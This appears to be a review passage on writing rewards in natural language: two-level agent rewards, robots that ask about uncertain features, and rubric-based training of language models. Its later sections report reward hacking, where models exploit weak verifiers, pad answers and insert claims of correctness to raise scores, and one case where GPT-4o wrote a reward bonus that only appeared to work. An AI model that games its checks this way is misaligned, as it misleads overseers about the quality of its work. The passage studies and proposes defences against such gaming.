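A list of sub-goals states what should happen and usually leaves out how. One remedy is to give the agent separate instructions for each. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, did this for two-level agents. A person describes the desired behaviour in words, and a language model turns the description into code for two extra rewards:

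reward for choosing a subtask = task reward earned during it + extra reward (previous subtask, state, new subtask)

reward for an action = reward for completing the subtask + extra reward (state, current subtask, action)

The brackets list what each extra reward can depend on. An ordinary "flat" reward depends only on the state and the action, so it can't express some simple preferences. For example, the designer might want the agent to stay off a carpet on its way to the key but not mind if it crosses the carpet for other reasons. The state shows where the agent is but not why it is going there. The lower level's reward can use the current subtask to tell the two cases apart.

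Qian and colleagues tested the idea in three simulations, in which agents delivered supplies in a disaster area, moved apples and eggs to a sink, or made a salad. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards for each method and task. The table gives the share of trained agents that fully met each instruction. For the two methods that used GPT-4o, it counts only agents that also completed the task.

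| Instruction | Task reward only | Flat extra reward | Two-level extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before the other | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 0% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

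The comparison is uneven for the instructions about alternating objects or finishing one type first. A flat reward can't express either without a record of the last delivery, and the state didn't include one. The salad task is a fairer test, because a flat reward could in principle express the chopping order. GPT-4o wrote a working flat reward only once, since it had to infer from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. With named subtasks, it could refer to "chop onion".

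One of the flat rewards also appeared to follow an instruction without doing so. It contained a bonus for picking up the same type of object as the last one delivered. GPT-4o had set the last type to −1, with a comment that the program would infer the real value from context. The code contained no such step, so the agent presumably never received the bonus. A person who read only the label "consistency bonus" would have thought that the reward covered the instruction.

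Qian and colleagues then recruited 40 people online to judge the agents and kept the data from the 30 who passed attention checks, half for the rescue task and half for the salad task. Participants read the instructions, watched videos of agents trained with both methods, and rated how well each agent followed the instructions from 1 to 5. They didn't know which method had produced which agent.

| Instruction | Average rating, flat reward | Average rating, two-level reward |
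|---|---|---|
| Finish one type of supplies first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Chop in the given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |
| Rescue task overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |

Both methods received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. This fits the simulation results, because the state already shows whether the agent is carrying something. The videos included only agents that had completed the task, so the ratings exclude the rewards that failed.

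This is good evidence that two-level rewards can make agents follow written instructions more closely. But the participants judged the agents against instructions the researchers had supplied, not against their own wishes. A designer could use this method to add "Use the key to open the door" as an instruction about how to get through, but it would not help a designer who never thought of the door breaking.

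### Asking about what is missing

A system could help with that by naming what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) describes a robot that learns a reward from people's demonstrations. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance from its hand to a laptop. If a person carries a cup past the laptop at 30, 31 and 29 centimetres, the distance probably matters to them. If the distances are 10, 45 and 25 centimetres, either the person doesn't care or the demonstrations failed to show that they do. The robot treats such variation as a sign that it should ask. (These distances are illustrative.)

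The researchers tested whether people give better demonstrations when the robot asks a question in words. Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. They knew the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person tried three conditions. In the first, the robot simply asked for a demonstration. In the second, it first performed the movement it rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was always the right one.

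After learning from the new demonstrations, the robot chose slightly better movements only when it had named the feature. In that case, its score rose by 2.1% of the range between the worst and best movements. The score fell by 1.8% of that range when the robot had given no information and by 1.6% when it had shown its movement. These differences were statistically significant but small.

The results also depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot treated the new demonstrations as mainly about that feature. When the researchers switched this weighting off, its score fell by 0.017, much as in the other conditions. When they used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The sentence may therefore help mainly by giving the robot good reason to assume what the person is trying to show.

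Seeing the robot move helped participants less than a sentence naming the missing feature. Those who saw the movement often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn, even though they had just heard the complete list of objectives. This supports the idea that omissions are hard to spot from behaviour alone. However, naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it. Five preferred the named feature, five preferred to see the movement and two preferred no guidance.

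The robot's question was itself ambiguous. When it expressed uncertainty about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, keeping the mug closer to the laptop than they had without the question. Others moved the mug as far away as they could. The question named the feature the robot was unsure about but did not specify what people should demonstrate, much as "Go to the door" does not specify where the agent should stop. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

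The same team's follow-up asked people to choose between movements instead of demonstrating them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, showed twelve people pairs of simulated movements and asked which they preferred, with ten pairs for each of two tasks. The study varied two things:

- **Starting beliefs:** The robot either kept everything it had learned from earlier demonstrations or discarded what it had learned about the poorly demonstrated feature. Discarding it led the robot to choose pairs that differed in that feature.
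- **Explanation:** The robot either asked only for a preference or also named the feature and asked people to focus on it.

Each participant tried all four combinations. Both changes significantly improved the robot's learned reward, and using them together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither was clearly better than the other when used alone.

Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. They reduced average workload, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 24.7 to 17.6 with the original starting beliefs and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the revised ones. Explanations did not significantly change how well participants felt they could express what the robot needed to learn, and participants' rankings of the four combinations showed no significant preference. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared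 with everything else.

The simulations give that worry some support. When the robot kept directing attention to the same feature, its learned reward sometimes stopped improving or got worse after more questions. The answers contained information about the named feature but none about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, but have not yet tested this with people.

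Both studies make correction easier than it would be in practice. The participants knew all the objectives in advance, and the robot always named the feature that needed attention. The results therefore show that a sentence can help people convey a wish they already have in mind, but not that it would remind a designer of one they had forgotten.

The methods also need a list of possible features to ask about. In the simulations, the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that a "typical human" would not consider necessary. If the answer was unclear, the model had to label the feature unnecessary. This avoids pointless questions about forks and apples, but someone with an unusual reason to keep the cup away from a bowl might never be asked about it. In *Door Key*, the agent could ask whether breaking the door matters only if the list included the door's condition and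 the language model kept it there.

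## What happens when language models are trained on written criteria?

Developers also use rewards written in words to train language models on open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice. Ordinary code can't check whether such an answer is good, so each question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A second language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria the answer meets.

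Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the criteria as "modular, interpretable subgoals". The comparison fits: each criterion is a sentence, the verifier is its completion test and the weights are the payment rule. But a milestone marks a step on the way to a result, while a criterion describes the finished answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

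reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about mistakes had a weight of 0.9, and an answer met them by avoiding the mistake. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for the question "My baby has a fever. What should I do?"

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
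|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Advises regular feeds | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.66 |

The two answers earn the same reward, although only Answer A contains the advice that matters most for a newborn.

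Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Their best version scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained on a single overall rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating, instead of using the weighted sum above. The researchers describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but harder to tune.

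Written criteria often make up a language model's whole reward, while the sub-goals in *Door Key* only add bonuses to a task reward. An agent in *Door Key* that collects every bonus still misses the task reward if it never reaches the green square. When the criteria are the whole reward, a language model earns full reward for a useless answer that meets all of them. Potential-based shaping can't prevent this, because it preserves the best policy for a separate task reward, which doesn't exist in this case.

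### When the verifier gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model earns reward for criteria it does not meet. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

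Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, acted as judges but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of the judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated what share of this new credit was false:

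exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was false. Credit counted as false only if all three judges rejected the criterion, so the true rates are probably higher. The judges can also be wrong, but on a separate set of answers they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

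The medical rate was already 39% at the first check, although the weak verifier had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria before training. One likely reason is that the untrained model met only about a quarter of the rubric by weight, so false credits made up a large share of all credit, as they did for the robot detector when successes were rare.

In medicine, the exploitation rate for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model's score with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it ended at 0.316. Training with the weak verifier therefore still helped on this benchmark, but continuing past step 200 undid some of the gain.

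### How verifiers go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. The examples below apply them to the fever rubric.

| Kind of error | Share | What the verifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match | 36.0% | Credits a criterion with several parts when only some are present | The answer lists two warning signs, not three |
| Unstated content | 34.6% | Credits something the answer only implies | The answer says "call a doctor if worried", and the verifier infers that this covers newborns |
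| Imprecise match | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or the general topic | The answer says that a very high fever needs urgent care but does not mention age |

The last kind of error resembles rewarding a Crafter agent for "chop grass" when it had chopped a tree. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total.

GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions behind this classification, partly from the verifiers' written explanations, which are not always reliable. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that even when leading models correctly chose between two answers, 20% to 30% of their explanations were flawed. So although the three kinds are useful for finding faults in a rubric, they may not describe how the verifier reached its verdict.

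A verifier can replace a criterion with one of its own. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that had to check whether a coding agent read a file before editing it. The agent had just created the file, so the judge treated the file's contents as known and marked the criterion as met.

A model can also learn to raise the verifier's score by adding claims that its answer is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained a science model first on example answers written to satisfy rubrics and then with rubric rewards. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for language such as claims to be correct or to meet the requirements. When the same verifier regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model trained with a different first stage used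 almost none of this language, and its score barely changed.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

Even an accurate verifier can enforce only the criteria on the list. To test whether enforcing those criteria was enough, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained using the strong verifier. The judges did this twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

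With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had become worse:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
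| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers covered more of the required content but also contained more padding and mistakes.

The judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions probably widened the gap, but they describe a reasonable standard for medical advice, and all three judges rated the trained model lower overall.

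The size of the decline also depended on the verifier and the questions. With the strong verifier, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. These figures come from a separate comparison, so the medical figures differ slightly from the table. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

### Criteria that reward adding more

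Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 criteria by what the verifier had to check, and measured the weighted percentage of each type that was met before and after training.

| What the criterion checks | Share of rubric weight | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
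| Includes safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Respects a constraint, such as inventing nothing | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five types, which reward the presence of something, make up 90.2% of the weight, while the last two, which reward the absence of faults, make up 8.6%. The largest gain was in safety advice, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without using the details of the case.

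This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add. It is hard to notice that no sentence forbids breaking the door for the same reason, but a long answer leaves room for far more errors that the criteria don't cover.

Suppose a sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion of weight 0.7 and a 30% chance of being false. If no criterion penalises that falsehood, adding the sentence raises the expected weight of the criteria met by 0.07 and carries no penalty if false. The model scores highest on average by adding it and every similar sentence.

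The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. Among answers to the same question during training, those that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false did not rise, so the extra errors apparently came from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a model on a more balanced rubric, which would have tested the explanation directly.

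A later audit supports this. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 12,147 cases in which a judge working without the rubric preferred a lower-scoring answer to the one with the highest rubric score. In a third of the cases, the top-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. Loosely worded criteria accounted for another 29%, faulty answer keys for 14%, and missing requirements for useful content for 1% or less. Language models wrote the rubrics and classified the failures, so these shares may differ for rubrics written by experts.

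### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up scores on the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a model that misses a crucial criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as Answer B does in the fever example. In the paper's test, a model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the advice to seek care.

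The ProRubric study tested the explanation by keeping the medical criteria the same and changing how the verdicts became a reward. One version grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In another, the verifier scored the whole list at once. ProRubric itself rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

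The table shows two scores for a model with 4 billion parameters. The coverage score uses detailed criteria like those in training. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, to judge whether the answer gets the main decision right.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
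| Criteria added up, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria scored as a whole | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length alone does not explain the decline. Every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one. The way the criteria are combined therefore explains part of the decline, and missing penalties could well explain much of the rest.

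The choice of groups can also change which answer scores higher. If the fever rubric's two safety criteria (urgent care and aspirin) form a group, Answer A stays at 0.66 and Answer B drops to 1.0 ÷ 2.9 = 0.34. If urgent care and warning signs form a group instead, Answer A drops to 0.31 and Answer B only to 0.41, so the worse answer scores higher. Someone who understands the medicine has to check the groups as well as the criteria.

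Appropriateness also fell in science and general dialogue, but it rose in writing tasks. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time.

### What the readable criteria made possible

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list interpretability first among the reasons for using rubrics, because a single score makes it hard to understand why an answer did well. Mahmoud and colleagues' findings support this. A single score would have been enough to show that the training reward and the judges' ratings diverged. Because the reward consisted of separate verdicts on written criteria, they could also identify which verdicts had wrongly given credit and see that the trained model had gained most on safety advice while doing worse on constraints.

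Developers can use such findings to fix specific criteria. If the verifier wrongly gives credit for "Lists at least three warning signs", they can split it into three criteria or tell the verifier to count the signs. If the reward for safety advice rises on every question, they can require advice that fits the case.

Some of this checking is possible before training. Anyone could have counted how much of the criteria's weight rewarded the presence of content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how the reward changed when the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases were edited. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. These results would give a designer good reason to change the reward before training.

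The criteria in the fever rubric are readable and each looks sensible, but they don't show that a model will respond by writing three times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues discovered the decline in quality by asking judges to ignore the rubric, and the criteria then helped to explain it.

### Repairing a rubric before training

One repair is to test each criterion on the verifier. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), an expert grades an answer by hand and checks that the verifier gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the verifier's verdict changes too. One criterion for a poem was to "avoid alliteration", and the verifier marked "his heart" as a violation. The expert reworded the criterion to specify repeated initial consonant sounds in stressed syllables, which solved the problem. This method suits vague wording,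 but it takes expert time for every criterion and may not reveal a missing criterion.

RubricArmor looks for missing criteria automatically. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives it full reward. RubricArmor searches for such answers in up to seven rounds:

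1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The verifier confirms that the answer earns full reward, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric to detect the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses reward and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

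When one of two answers was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics gave it the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

They also trained three models on the rubrics and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though often narrowly. For the smallest model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the next-best method reached 22.8%. For the newest model, RubricArmor reached 42.4% and the next-best method 42.2%.

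These results show that the rubrics are better, but they don't measure how much false credit the models earned during training. As indirect evidence, the researchers report that RubricArmor came first on every measure adjusted for length or style, so its models did not win merely by writing more. They also acknowledge that the separate judge can make mistakes, which may end up in the rubric.

Dai and colleagues used a similar process and found that one repair is rarely enough. In one case, an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat needed advice on preventing a stroke. The high-scoring answer gave the patient too few points for age on a standard risk scale and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the test results to justify it. The original rubric penalised neither mistake. After the researchers' system added criteria for both, the average reward for the model's answers fell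 from 0.94 to 0.48.

Across training runs with a smaller model, however, the attacker found a new weakness in 247 of 293 rubrics after the first repair. In a related measurement, the repairs still cut the average lead of the attacker's answer over an honest one from 0.43 to 0.01. Adding the attacker to training also raised the final model's score on HealthBench Professional, a separate set of 525 tasks written by physicians, from 0.506 to 0.533.

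Any claim that a rubric resists attack also depends on who checks the attacks. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) applied three checking set-ups to the same attacks and scores. Depending on the set-up, between 33.3% and 75.6% of the attacks counted as successful.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reasoned that a model can exploit a criterion most easily when it counts toward the reward every time. Their method therefore keeps the rubric unchanged but, at each training step, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of a question's criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the weighted share from the rest. GRPO compares only answers scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

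The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge progress on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Claude gave from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
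| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Removing some of the criteria (dropout) helped in nearly every comparison, but it only slowed the decline in scores. By step 600, the largest science model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points from a similar peak with 50% dropout. With 60% dropout, the medical score was slightly lower than without dropout. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

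Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block Dropout improved the scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

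If every criterion is equally likely to be removed, dropout reduces each one's influence on training by the same proportion on average. This makes shortcuts less dependable, but it doesn't change the balance between criteria that check for presence and those that check for absence. If the fever rubric has no penalty for false statements, removing criteria at random won't add one.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

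Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a cheaper way to detect when training has stopped helping. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write those same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average of (log P(answer without the rubric) − log P(answer with the rubric))

The gap is averaged over tokens, the units of text in which the model writes. It is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it contributes log(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about −0.22.

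The signal followed the three judges' rubric scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each training run. With the weak verifier, the signal and the judges' scores both peaked partway through training, while the verifier's own reward kept rising. In medical runs with models of three sizes, stopping at the signal's peak left the judges' score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the verifier's highest reward. The benefit of stopping at the right time was therefore small in these runs.

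The signal also can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, because it compares the model's ordinary answers with answers written to satisfy the same rubric. With the strong verifier, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. To catch that failure, a developer has to ask people or judges who have not seen the rubric to compare answers from before and after training.
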